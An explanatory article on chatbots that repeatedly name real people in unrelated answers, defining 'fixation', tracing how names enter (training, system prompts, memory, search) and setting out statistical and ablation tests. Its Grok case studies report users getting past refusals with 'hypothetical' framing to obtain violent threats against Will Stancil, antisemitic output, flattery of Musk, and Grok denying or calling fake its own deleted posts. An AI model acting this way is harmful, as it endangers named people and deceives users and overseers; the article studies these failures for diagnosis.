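# When chatbots keep bringing up particular real people in unrelated conversations

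## What counts as fixation, and where a name can come from

A chatbot is a product that answers messages with text from a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are the best-known examples. Chatbots can name real people whom nobody asked about. Suppose a user asks how long to simmer red lentils for soup. The chatbot answers twenty minutes and suggests lemon at the end. It then gives the full name of a nearby town's deputy mayor, whom the user has never heard of, and adds that the deputy mayor has drawn criticism over a parking contract.

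One such answer is an oddity, but if thousands of people asking about soup, tyres and homework all get the deputy mayor's name, the deputy mayor has a serious problem and the company behind the chatbot has a fault to find. Few well-documented cases fit that description exactly. Much of what companies and researchers know about the causes comes from related cases, in which a chatbot kept returning to a subject, a word or an invented name, and that evidence only partly applies to real people.

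### Four conditions

An *unprompted mention* is a real person's name in an answer when the user neither asked about that person nor asked anything to which the person is relevant. The *target* is the real person whom the chatbot keeps naming. A *fixation* has to meet four conditions:

1. The target is real, and a reader could work out who it is.
2. The user did not ask about the target, and the target is not relevant to what the user did ask.
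3. The mention recurs in separate conversations with different users.
4. It recurs more often than the base rate.

The word "fixation" describes output. It does not attribute an interest, a grudge or any other mental state to the model.

An office with a single holder can identify someone as surely as a full name does, while a first name alone usually identifies nobody. Deciding whether a mention is relevant takes more judgement, which counting cannot replace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar problem with words, in which the company's models came to overuse goblins and gremlins in metaphors. When OpenAI looked for other overused creatures, it added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list, but most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate, which somebody could only establish by reading them in context.

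The last condition needs two more terms. The *mention rate* is the share of answers to a defined set of prompts in which the target's name appears. The *base rate* is the mention rate expected without the fault. An investigator can estimate it from an earlier version of the chatbot, another model or comparable people, then measure the excess by comparing the two proportions. OpenAI compared its models with their predecessors in roughly this way and found that the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often after GPT-5.1 was released. Without such a comparison, an investigator can mistake the effect of ordinary fame for a fault. For example, a chatbot explaining compound interest may well credit a saying about it to Albert Einstein, as many books do. The mention is irrelevant and will recur across users, but if every other model mentions him just as often, it isn't a fault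 particular to this chatbot.

### Cases near the line

If a user asks why a trade bill stalled and the chatbot names the head of state, that isn't fixation, however often it happens, because the name is relevant. The same name in a lentil recipe would be irrelevant, which is one condition for fixation. Whether it counts as fixation then depends mostly on whether the chatbot uses the name more often than its base rate would predict, since heads of state appear in so much text.

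False claims are easy to confuse with fixation because both can damage a reputation. Suppose a user asks about a local solicitor and the chatbot makes up a criminal record for them. The harm may be severe, but the user asked about the solicitor, so this case again does not meet the relevance condition. None of the four conditions concerns truth, so a fixation on the deputy mayor could consist entirely of correct statements, and correcting false statements would not cure a fixation.

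Memory features produce a different kind of case. Google's Personal Intelligence lets its Gemini chatbot draw on a user's email, photos and other data, and Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, lists among its known faults that it might suggest an anniversary dinner for "a partner you are no longer with". Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, warns users of "over-personalization", in which the model connects unrelated topics, and mentions divorce as something it may handle badly. A former partner is a real, identifiable person whose name can come up repeatedly in unrelated conversations, but those conversations are all with the same user. Even if this happened to a million users, the product would be naming a million former partners, and none would be a target in the sense used here, which requires the same person to come up with different users.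 The person distressed is the user. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a set of tests for personalised assistants, separates two faults that such a case can combine: using private information in the wrong setting, such as a past interest in facial surgery in a hotel recommendation, and using personal information when the question called for none.

Invented characters easily meet the statistical conditions but fail the first condition, because they are not real people. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four models write 20,000 stories from bare prompts such as "Write a story". A character called Elias appeared in 26.5% of them, and the name was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports a similar pattern across more models and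 four languages: on average, a model gave its most frequent name to more than a fifth of its characters. Popularity among parents does not explain this, because the five most common generated names and the five most common in civil registries had no overlap in English, Spanish or German, and shared only Leo in French. A fixation on a subject also fails the first condition. For example, Engadget's *Grok gave X users its opinion on ‘white genocide’ in South Africa* reported that Grok attached remarks about South Africa to an answer about the television channel HBO. Both kinds of fixation are still useful for studying causes.

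The hardest cases to classify arise on social media. Users of X can call Grok into a public discussion by tagging it, and Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Asking Grok* that 79.8% of 169,137 such requests were replies inside existing threads. Many are of the form "Is this true?", which can't be understood without the post above it. If that post accuses a footballer of something, a reply about the footballer is relevant and doesn't count as fixation, though it could look like fixation in a screenshot that shows only the request and the reply.

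But suppose the footballer came up ten posts earlier, the discussion has moved on to train fares, and the chatbot still mentions him in its answer about fares. That mention is unprompted, though it may not count as a fixation, because a thread is best treated as one conversation, however many people take part. To show a fixation, the chatbot would have to bring him up in threads where nobody had mentioned him.

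### Where a name can enter

The lentil question goes through several stages before the chatbot answers, and the deputy mayor's name could enter at any of six points.

The earliest source of a name is the model's training, months before the conversation. A model's *trained weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine which words it predicts. In the first and longest stage of training, software adjusts the weights until the model predicts a huge collection of documents well. The people in those documents, who need not be famous, leave traces in the weights. X says that it may share public posts and profiles, including display names and biographies, with Grok's developer xAI to train and fine-tune the model.

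In later stages of training, the model writes several answers to the same request, and human raters, another model or an automatic check gives each a score, called a *reward signal*. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Because the score covers the whole answer, training also reinforces incidental features that tend to appear in high-scoring answers. OpenAI had a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. On 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without them, though nobody had intended this. Training could in principle reinforce a person's name in the same way, but the goblin case involved no real person.

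*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on chosen example answers. The developer collects answers of the kind it wants, and the software adjusts the weights to make that wording more probable. People may write the examples, or a model may, and in the second case the model's habits go back in with them. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and describes a loop in which rewarded answers became examples that strengthened the habit. The amount of text involved can be small. OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a model with public training data, and Hamilton and Mimno searched the stories it saw in the later stages of training, fine-tuning among them. Only 3,053 of 78,958 contained Elias, a lighthouse or any of nine other stock words. They compared frequencies and did not retrain the model without those stories, so the link is suggestive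 and no more. (A company can also alter a model's behaviour on purpose: Anthropic once made Claude bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated answers, as 404 Media's *Why did Grok start talking about white genocide* recalls.)

Everything else reaches the model as text. When the user presses "send", the product combines the lentil question with other material, and the model reads all of this text, called the *context*, before answering. *Context contamination* occurs when something in the context shapes the answer despite having no bearing on the question.

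The *system prompt*, which holds the operator's standing instructions, comes at the top of the context. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's apps use one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage certain behaviour. That information can include real people's names. The version of 9 November 2026 in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) names the winner and the loser of the 2024 US presidential election and tells the model not to mention this unless it is relevant to the question. Under that prompt, both names are in the context even when a user asks an unrelated question. For its current models, Anthropic publishes only the version it uses in some chats with web search off, so outsiders cannot check what names the other versions contain.

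A name can also come from the *thread*, meaning the earlier messages. In a private chat these are the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, but on X strangers write most of them. The system prompt can change how much they matter. In July 2025 xAI traced offensive answers partly to instructions telling Grok to match the tone and context of a post. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company's finding that these instructions led Grok to reinforce leanings already in the thread.

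*Profile data* is what the platform holds about the person asking. X says it may use a person's profile, posts, interests and engagement with other posts to personalise Grok. If the user once argued with the deputy mayor on X, that record may include the name. X does not explain how much of the record goes into the context of any one answer.

*Saved memory* consists of facts from a user's earlier conversations that the product stores and places in later ones. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, relevant information from past chats "may be added to new ones", and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* also lists files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude's memory has been a set of separate entries since July 2026, which the model reads and updates during conversations. Since a user's full history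 doesn't fit into the context, software has to select what to include, and it can select badly. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of long-term memory, describes a user who asked for documentaries about deep-sea exploration and whose stored memories included a fear of deep water. The shared word "deep" brought the memory in, and the answer warned the user about the phobia instead of recommending films. *OP-Bench* (2026), which tests for the same kind of fault, found that memory systems fetched a substantial number of entries even for questions unrelated to anything stored. A memory system could bring an old email to the town hall into the soup question in the same way.

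The sixth point is *retrieval*, the fetching of web pages or posts into the context. Grok decides whether to search X and the web, according to X, and a search can bring back more than the question needs. For example, a recipe on a local newspaper's site may share its page with a headline about the parking contract. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and picked up an invented name from a viral meme, according to an xAI explanation quoted by Willison. One entry point can also lead to another. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use remembered details to word a web search, so a stored home town could turn a general question about lentils into a local search that returns local names.

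Some operators then pass the finished text through a *name filter*, a rule outside the model that blocks any answer containing a listed name. Because the filter only blocks answers, it can't introduce a name.

These routes reach different sets of users. A name in the weights can turn up for anyone who uses the model, and a name in a system prompt can turn up for anyone who gets that version of the prompt, even if those users have nothing in common. A web page affects the users whose questions lead to it, and a thread affects the people in it. Profile data and saved memory normally affect one user, so they are an unlikely origin for a fixation unless the same person appears in many users' records, as a celebrity might. Who sees the name is therefore an early clue to where it came from. A firmer test is *ablation*, which means removing one input or instruction at a time and checking whether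 the mentions stop. If the deputy mayor still appears when the lentil question is the only text in the context, the name is coming from the weights.

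## The people chatbots have singled out

The three episodes that come closest to a chatbot fixating on a real person all involve Grok and took place in 2025. Two happened on 8 July, the day Grok also praised Hitler and xAI switched off its text replies. On the public evidence, none of the three meets all four conditions.

### Cindy Steinberg

That morning an X user posted a screenshot from a TikTok video in which a woman reacted to a crude comment about women in the military. Another user tagged Grok and asked, "Who is this lady?" According to Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update*, Grok answered that she was Cindy Steinberg, said an X account was hers, and attributed a hateful remark to her about children killed in that month's floods in Texas. Then it commented on her surname: "Every damn time, as they say." People post that phrase under Jewish surnames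 as an antisemitic meme, and when users asked Grok what it meant, Grok described the stereotype behind it.

The woman in the screenshot had nothing to do with any of this. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* reports that what appears to be the same video was on TikTok as early as 2021, four years before the floods. The X account did exist and had posted a remark of that kind, but Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes it as a troll account. Its profile picture seems to have come from another woman's social media, and Business Standard reported that she complained publicly about the misuse. xAI's statement that day did not explain how the account's name ended up in an answer about an unrelated photograph.

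The Cindy Steinberg persona was almost certainly invented. CBS News called her "seemingly fictional", and 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a video reconstruction of the day by a careers nonprofit that covers AI risk, concluded that she did not exist. But real people have that name. GCN's *X's chatbot Grok faces backlash after spreading extremist misinformation* reported that the Cindy Steinberg who directs policy and advocacy at the US Pain Foundation had issued a statement distancing herself from the incident and making clear that she had not made the comments. GCN, an Irish LGBTQ+ news outlet, paraphrased the statement rather than quoting it, so the evidence for her response is one second-hand report. If the report is right, the invented name caused trouble for three real women: the one in the video, the one whose picture the troll used, and one who was actually called Cindy Steinberg.

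Grok kept using Steinberg's name after the mistaken identification. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* described the chatbot as "seemingly fixated" on her and reported that it had begun to mention her unprompted in other posts. CBS News said Grok conceded several times that it had identified the wrong woman but kept referring to Steinberg, sometimes later in the same conversation.

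Engadget's main example is weaker than it looks, though. It is the answer in which Grok recommended Hitler, and Fox Business' *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, goes on antisemitic tirade* quotes a post from the same tirade that refers to "radicals like Cindy Steinberg". According to NPR, Grok was answering a user who asked which historical figure would be best suited "to deal with this problem". The question appeared under a post by Andrew Torba, founder of the social network Gab, who was celebrating Grok's behaviour. If the thread was already about Steinberg, Grok's mention of her was prompted. The repeated mentions within one conversation don't count towards a fixation either.

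That leaves Engadget's general report that Grok brought her up in other posts. If it is accurate, the case comes close to meeting the conditions on relevance and recurrence. It probably meets the base rate condition too, because an obscure name should almost never come up, and a few dozen stray mentions would be far above that rate. But the coverage doesn't say how many times Grok used the name. The closest figure is from sixteen members of Congress, who wrote in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that Grok had repeated an antisemitic trope over 100 times in an hour. They gave no source for this count of the trope. Many of those posts may not have named Steinberg, and some may have been replies to people asking what the phrase meant.

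xAI deleted many of the posts. By 80,000 Hours' reconstruction it disabled Grok's text replies at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, and that evening it announced that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Days later the company apologised and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours, as KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reported.

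### Will Stancil

Musk's phrase "too compliant" fits Grok's treatment of Will Stancil that same day much better. Stancil is a Minnesota lawyer and political commentator with about 100,000 followers on X who ran for the state legislature in 2024. He was among the first to draw attention to Grok's remarks about Jewish surnames, and by the evening Grok had produced many violent sexual posts about him.

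*Grok Will Stancil Rape Threats / Lawsuit* (2025), an entry in the internet culture wiki Know Your Meme, gives the order of events. A user replied to one of Stancil's posts, tagged Grok and asked a hostile question that included Stancil's full name. Stancil joined the thread and argued with Grok's answers. Another user then mocked him for losing an argument with a chatbot, and Grok replied with a joke about who was next for a "roast". Others began asking it to roast Stancil in increasingly sexual terms. Grok refused some early requests, according to 80,000 Hours, but users got around the refusals by calling the scenario hypothetical. The resulting posts described sexual assault and murder, and some purported to help people break into his home.

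Stancil said he had counted hundreds of such posts by the end of the day, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025). The company eventually deleted the worst of them, but he had already taken screenshots.

No lawsuit appears to have followed. On 8 July Stancil invited lawyers to get in touch, and the next day he told a local television station that he was "considering" suing, as TheWrap's *X User Threatens to Sue Elon Musk After Grok AI Devises Plan* reported. The Know Your Meme entry has "Lawsuit" in its title but describes only a threat to sue.

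Stancil is real, his full name was in the posts, and many different users received them. But this was not fixation, because those users had asked about him. A mention rate would be useless to an investigator here, since any chatbot that answers a question about Stancil will name him. The useful measure is how often Grok refused. Stancil made the same point when he asked Grok why it was publishing things it "wouldn't dare" publish two days earlier.

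A crowd of users kept bringing up Stancil, and Grok kept supplying them with material. Stancil told the Star Tribune that the people asking for the answers unnerved him more than the answers themselves, and he compared the day to a feeding frenzy. The source of the name affects whether the case fits the definition, and also how the company could diagnose it. An engineer looking for a stray input that put Stancil's name into answers would not have found one, because the name was in the users' requests.

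### Elon Musk

In November 2025 Grok singled out Elon Musk, the owner of the company that makes it. Users shared answers in which Grok ranked Musk above almost anyone they compared him with. For example, it judged him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and placed his intellect among the greatest in history. Many of the posts later disappeared. On 20 November Musk wrote on X that *adversarial prompting* had manipulated Grok into praising him to an absurd degree. Adversarial prompting means wording a request to push a model into an answer it would not normally give.

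Musk's explanation, which blames the prompts, has some merit. Once the first examples had spread, people competed to get sillier ones, and a user who asks Grok to compare Musk with a famous athlete is probably hoping for an answer to screenshot. But "who is fitter?" is only mildly adversarial, and its wording doesn't explain why the answer favours Musk in particular. If the prompts alone were responsible, the same questions about another billionaire should have produced equally lavish praise for him.

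xAI's record also makes it harder to take the explanation on trust. In February 2025, as Czopek recounts, users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, confirmed that an employee had made the change and said the company had reversed it. In July, Grok 4 appeared to look up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Neither episode proves that anyone at xAI caused the flattery in November, but in both of them Grok gave Musk special treatment without any trick from a user.

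The episode is a weak case of fixation. Musk is identifiable, and many users got such answers, but in most of the comparisons the user had supplied his name. Only answers to open questions could count as unprompted mentions, such as when a user asked who was the greatest at something and Grok named Musk, and then only if he had no plausible claim to the title. Like a head of state, he is also mentioned unusually often in general. The examples mainly suggest favouritism, a skewed judgement of a person the user has already brought up.

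### Why the record is mostly about Grok

Grok is prominent in these cases largely because it answers in public on X, where other people can compare its answers, take screenshots and ask it about them. The Steinberg posts attracted a crowd within hours. Someone who gets a stranger's name in a private chat with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini sees one odd answer and can't tell whether anyone else has seen the same name. A similar fault in a private chatbot might go on for weeks before enough users complained to reveal a pattern, and the company's own staff would be best placed to notice it. It is therefore impossible to tell from the record whether Grok is more prone to fixation than its competitors.

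X also lets outside researchers collect posts in bulk. For *Grok in the Wild*, a study of how people use Grok on X, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) gathered 41,735 interactions between 15 August and 17 November 2025. They collected 500 English-language conversations a day, spread across the hours in proportion to Grok's traffic. For each one they saved Grok's reply, the post that called Grok, the post above that and the post that began the thread, for a total of 142,895 posts. They checked a language model's labels against their own on a sample of 100, then had the model sort the interactions into categories of use.

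More than 7.1 million posts tagged Grok in the last seven days of August, and over the whole study period it replied to about 62% of the posts that tagged it. Roughly half the sampled interactions were requests for information, and about a fifth were fact-checks. Users also asked Grok to identify or describe particular people in posts, which is how the Steinberg episode began.

After 48 hours, half of these replies had 20 views or fewer and three quarters had no likes, whereas the posts that started the threads had a median of 39,304 views. Even public replies can therefore go unnoticed. If Grok mentioned the deputy mayor in a few hundred unrelated answers, each might reach a dozen people, none of whom had ever heard of the deputy mayor. The incidents that became news also involved something else that drew attention, such as Hitler, sexual violence or the owner's vanity. A fixation on an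 obscure person could easily have happened on X without being reported in the press.

Mei and colleagues were not looking for fixations and did not count names, and their sample would have been too small to detect one reliably. Grok posted an average of about 8,500 English replies an hour, or 204,000 a day, so 500 conversations amount to about one reply in 400. If a name turned up wrongly in 100 English replies on a single day, the chance of catching at least one of them would be about one in five. In half of the conversations, the user had also called Grok from deep inside a thread, and the researchers did not collect the posts in between, so a name that seemed to come from nowhere might have appeared in one of those posts. The collection period also missed the Steinberg and Stancil posts, which came five weeks before it began, and Musk's statement about adversarial prompting, which came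 three days after it ended.

### Screenshots and deleted posts

There was no systematic sample, so the evidence for all three episodes is mostly screenshots that people chose to share. Grok's answers on 8 July were highly inconsistent. 80,000 Hours notes that users could goad it into praising Hitler, yet in reply to follow-up questions it condemned him as a genocidal monster. The screenshots that circulated showed the praise. Such screenshots are good evidence that a chatbot gave a particular answer, especially when several news organisations quote the same words. They are nearly useless for estimating how often a chatbot mentions someone, because people rarely screenshot ordinary answers.

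They also often lack the rest of the thread. In the Steinberg case, the 80,000 Hours reconstruction goes straight from the troll account's posts to Grok's reply, so a viewer could easily think someone had asked Grok about the troll. Mediaite's fuller sequence shows that the question was about a woman in an unrelated video.

Deletion removes most of what an investigator would want to check. Many of the posts about Stancil were gone by the following day. When a reporter for The Forward's *Calling itself ‘MechaHitler,’ Elon Musk’s AI tool spreads antisemitic conspiracies* asked the private version of Grok to explain the antisemitic posts, Grok repeatedly answered that it could not analyse them because critical content was "deleted or protected". Asking the original question again didn't recover the evidence either, because xAI had changed the system. By Wednesday morning, the question that had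 produced "Adolf Hitler" produced Nelson Mandela.

Mei and colleagues tried to retrieve each reply after 48 hours and could recover only 85%. When they spot-checked the rest, in most cases Grok's reply had disappeared along with the user's own post, so a missing post is not in itself a sign that a company is hiding something. In July, however, xAI said openly that it was removing posts, so a count of the surviving posts will undercount the worst ones.

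Grok's own accounts of these events are unreliable. The Intercept (2025) reported that in the days after 8 July, Grok told users the incident had never happened. Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* describes a separate viral post from that month in which Grok had answered as if it were Musk. After the post disappeared, Grok told people that a genuine screenshot of it was fake. Grok's admissions are no more reliable than its denials. It told Stancil and others that Musk's "recent tweaks" had loosened its filters, and several outlets quoted this as though it came from an insider. A language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour without access to the cause, and this one closely matched what people on X were already saying.

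### The cases side by side

The table also includes cases that are relevant to causes or harm but are not fixations on a real person. In two of them, chatbots hurt people in other ways. ChatGPT invented an accusation about the law professor Jonathan Turley, and Grok disclosed private details about the performer Siri Dahl. "Strong" evidence means a systematic count or an admission by the company, "fair" means consistent press reports, outside tests or a first-hand account, and "weak" means warnings without documented examples.

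| Case | Real, identifiable person | Unasked and irrelevant | Different users | Above base rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cindy Steinberg (Grok, July 2025) | Partly: invented persona, real namesake | In some posts | Probably | Probably, no count | Fair |
| Will Stancil (Grok, July 2025) | Yes | No | Yes | Not measured | Fair; the count is his own |
| Praise of Elon Musk (Grok, November 2025) | Yes | Seldom | Yes | Not measured | Fair |
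| Searches for Musk's opinions (Grok, July 2025) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Not measured | Fair |
| Jonathan Turley (ChatGPT, 2023) | Yes | Arguable | Not shown | Not measured | Fair |
| Siri Dahl (Grok) | Yes | No | Not shown | Not measured | Fair |
| Former partners (Gemini) | Yes | Yes | No, one user each | Not measured | Weak |
| South Africa replies (Grok, May 2025) | No, a subject | Yes | Yes | Very probably | Strong |
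| Goblins and gremlins (ChatGPT) | No, words | Usually | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Elias and other stock names (several models) | No, invented | Yes | Yes, in separate runs | Yes | Strong |
| Golden Gate Bridge (Claude) | No, a landmark | Yes | Yes | Yes, by design | Strong |

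## How to test for it and find the input responsible

An investigator can't calculate a mention rate from screenshots, so they have to generate new answers under known conditions. They write prompts on unrelated subjects, run each in a fresh session, find the names in the answers, and establish whom they refer to. People then judge whether each mention is relevant, and the investigator compares the result with a base rate. If the name turns up too often, the investigator can remove inputs to find the one responsible.

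### Collecting the answers

The prompts should resemble what people really ask, and the person being tested for should be irrelevant to all of them. To test whether a chatbot keeps bringing up a town's deputy mayor, an investigator might ask about soup, tyres and homework, but not parking, local elections or the town's history. It is best to choose all the prompts before reading any answers, because it is tempting afterwards to drop those whose answers didn't mention the person.

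Real users' prompts are better for testing than invented ones. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to let researchers publish the transcripts. At OpenAI, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had newer models replace the last answer in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour with those in the company's private data. The estimates were off by a factor of roughly three on average, close enough to tell a rare fault from a common one. They were far worse for faults involving tools and multi-step tasks, so WildChat prompts may give a poor estimate of how common a fixation is if it comes from web search.

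Real prompts also look less like tests, and a model may answer differently when it detects a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and genuine use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations.

Each prompt needs its own session. Once the deputy mayor comes up in a long chat, the name stays in the context and makes another mention more likely, so ten mentions in one chat are closer to one event than to ten. If the product has saved memory, opening a new chat isn't enough, and the investigator should use new accounts or switch memory off. Asking 2,000 different questions once each is better than asking 20 questions a hundred times each, because with only 20 questions, all the mentions might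 come from one question about bread, and the fault might be peculiar to that question.

The investigator should save every answer in full, with the date, the model version, the settings and any web pages the search returned. In 2026 a blogger asked several chatbots about the worst misconduct by American presidents and noticed that they left out Donald Trump until a question named him. This was the opposite of a fixation, but it raises the same problem of proof. The blogger got the result repeatedly and wrote it up, then tried again before publishing and found that only DeepSeek still left Trump out. The companies could have changed their models or system prompts, or web searches could have started returning different pages, but there is no way to tell without complete records from both dates. A model with public weights avoids much of this trouble because an investigator can keep a fixed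 copy and run it without web access.

### Detecting names and judging relevance

Software can pick out people's names, but a search for one exact spelling will miss misspellings, names written in other alphabets and phrases such as "the town's deputy mayor". It will also count other people with the same name. The investigator therefore has to work out who each hit refers to, using whatever the answer says about the person's job, town or employer. If the answer says too little to identify the person, the hit belongs in a separate "unresolved" count, because assigning it to the best-known person of that name would inflate the total.

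A study of disputed inventions shows that this can work well on a large scale. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models questions such as "Who invented the radio?" in twelve languages and collected 75,896 usable answers. For each invention, they gave a language model a checklist of rival claimants and had it mark which of them each answer named, in any language or spelling. A second model from another developer repeated the marking on answers from nine of the eleven models. The two agreed on 98.4% of 190,607 decisions about whether an answer named a particular person.

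Judging relevance is harder to automate, as OpenAI found with the word "frog". At least two people should judge each mention separately, without knowing which name is under suspicion, and the investigator should mix in mentions of other people so that they can't guess. The percentage of judgments on which they agree may overstate their reliability. When Guey and colleagues' two annotators judged whether an answer presented one inventor as undisputed, they agreed 97.0% of the time. But such answers were rare, and two annotators who nearly always say "no" will agree on most answers even if they disagree about which ones qualify. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.60.

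The question put to human judges needs to let them answer "relevant" or "can't tell" as easily as "irrelevant". Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. Human judges may well do the same.

### Choosing the base rate

A poor base rate can easily create a false alarm. Guey and colleagues' main finding was that the models named Alexander Popov, the Russian radio pioneer, in 85% of answers to questions in Russian and 48% of answers in the other languages. Popov was relevant to the question, so this was not fixation. But an investigator who tested a chatbot in Russian and took the base rate from English answers could find a similar excess even if the chatbot had no fault.

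Language hardly mattered for the most famous inventors. The models named the Wright brothers in 99% of English answers about the aeroplane and 98% of those in other languages, and named Isaac Newton practically every time in every language. Language mattered most for the less dominant claimants, and testing for a fixation on someone obscure would require a base rate for that kind of person. Longer answers also named more people. The comparison answers should therefore come from the same prompts as the test answers and match them in language and typical length.

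An earlier version of the same chatbot is usually the best comparison, because most of the product is unchanged. But if the earlier version already had the fault, the base rate will include it. Rates also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and its successor, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of that. Another company's model avoids the first problem, but it may write longer answers or have been trained on different text. A third option is to count mentions of comparable people, such as the deputy mayors of similar towns. If they all come up as often as the target, the chatbot may tend to name local officials in general.

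Guey and colleagues included a check of this kind in their study. The main claimants to the invention of magnetic resonance imaging are all associated with English, so changing the language of the question should not have affected who was credited, and it had little or no effect. A fixation test can use the comparable people in the same way. When base rates disagree, the cautious choice is the highest.

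### A worked example

Suppose people have complained that the chatbot keeps bringing up the deputy mayor. An investigator collects 2,000 answers to unrelated prompts, and six mention the deputy mayor. The previous version did so once in 10,000 answers, so the expected number in 2,000 is 0.2.

The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when events are rare and independent and their average is known. The chance of getting six or more when the average is 0.2 is

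P = 1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2²/2! + 0.2³/3! + 0.2⁴/4! + 0.2⁵/5!) ≈ 0.000000075,

or about 7.5 in 100 million. For a single name chosen in advance, this practically rules out luck.

A company might instead have software check every name on a list of 50,000. With so many names, some will look unusual by luck alone. The standard correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of names, which gives 0.05 ÷ 50,000, or 1 in a million. Six mentions still meet this threshold, but five would not, because their probability is about 2.3 in a million.

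The calculation depends on an accurate base rate. If "1 in 10,000" came from a single mention in 10,000 answers, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.6 in 10,000. Six mentions would then have a probability of about 1 in 1,000, which is still persuasive for one suspected name but far too weak for a screen of 50,000 names. Estimating the base rate therefore requires a much larger sample than the test does.

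Six mentions in 2,000 answers is a rate of 0.3%, but with so few mentions the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.65%. Finding no mentions wouldn't have ruled out a problem. A name with a true rate of 0.15% has a 5% chance of never appearing in 2,000 answers, and at that rate Grok's roughly 204,000 English replies a day would include about 300 mentions. Sheahan and Carroll's sample of 100,000 had a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a behaviour with a rate of only 0.003%.

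### Why a surprising name needs a fresh sample

Suppose nobody has complained, but an investigator reading the 2,000 answers notices that three mention the same retired football referee. If the referee's base rate is also 1 in 10,000, the probability of three or more mentions is about 1 in 870, which seems like strong evidence.

But the investigator picked the referee because of those three mentions. If 50,000 names all had this base rate, about 57 of them would appear three or more times by chance, and a careful reader would probably notice some of them. Most real names have much lower base rates, so a real list would produce fewer coincidences. Testing the referee on the same answers would count any such coincidence as evidence.

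The remedy is to collect another 2,000 answers and count only mentions of the referee, starting from zero. With one name under test, two or more mentions would occur by chance only about 1.8% of the time. If there are none, the first three were probably a coincidence, because a true rate of 0.15% would have produced at least one mention 95% of the time. Likewise, the screenshots that prompt an investigation justify running the test but don't count towards its result.

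### Removing one input at a time

Once the excess is established, ablation can show where the name comes from. The investigator runs the same prompts through several versions of the product, called arms, each missing one input. xAI used ablation on its own system prompt after Grok's posts of July 2025. The arms should run on the same days and in mixed order, so that an unannounced update affects all of them equally. Here is an invented result for a product with a more frequent fault than the one above:

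| Arm | Answers | Unprompted mentions | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full product | 2,000 | 40 | 2.0% |
| Without saved memory | 2,000 | 39 | 1.95% |
| Without the system prompt | 2,000 | 38 | 1.9% |
| Without search | 2,000 | 3 | 0.15% |

Counts of this size vary by about six from one run to the next, so 38 and 39 are not meaningfully different from 40. The drop to three is much larger than that. If search made no difference, each of the 43 mentions in the first and last arms would be equally likely to fall in either, and the probability of a split at least as lopsided as 40 to 3 in that direction would be about 1.5 in a billion.

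The three remaining mentions exceed the 0.2 expected at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, so a little of the excess may come from another source, such as the weights. A larger run without search would settle whether it does.

Removing an input shows whether it is *necessary*. In this example, most of the mentions depend on search, but they might also depend on something else that was present in every arm. To test whether search is *sufficient*, the investigator starts with a bare model, which receives only the user's question, and adds search alone. If about 40 mentions appear again, nothing else in the product is needed to produce them.

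Sometimes the mentions occur only when two inputs are present together. A system prompt might include an instruction to add a local detail where possible, while search supplies a local newspaper's page about the parking contract. Removing either one would stop the mentions, and adding either one alone to the bare model would produce none. In other cases, the name is in both a saved memory and a search result, and either may be enough to cause the mentions. Removing one leaves the other in place, so someone reading a table like the one above would wrongly rule out both. Only testing combinations can catch these cases. Three inputs give eight combinations, which requires 16,000 answers at 2,000 per combination.

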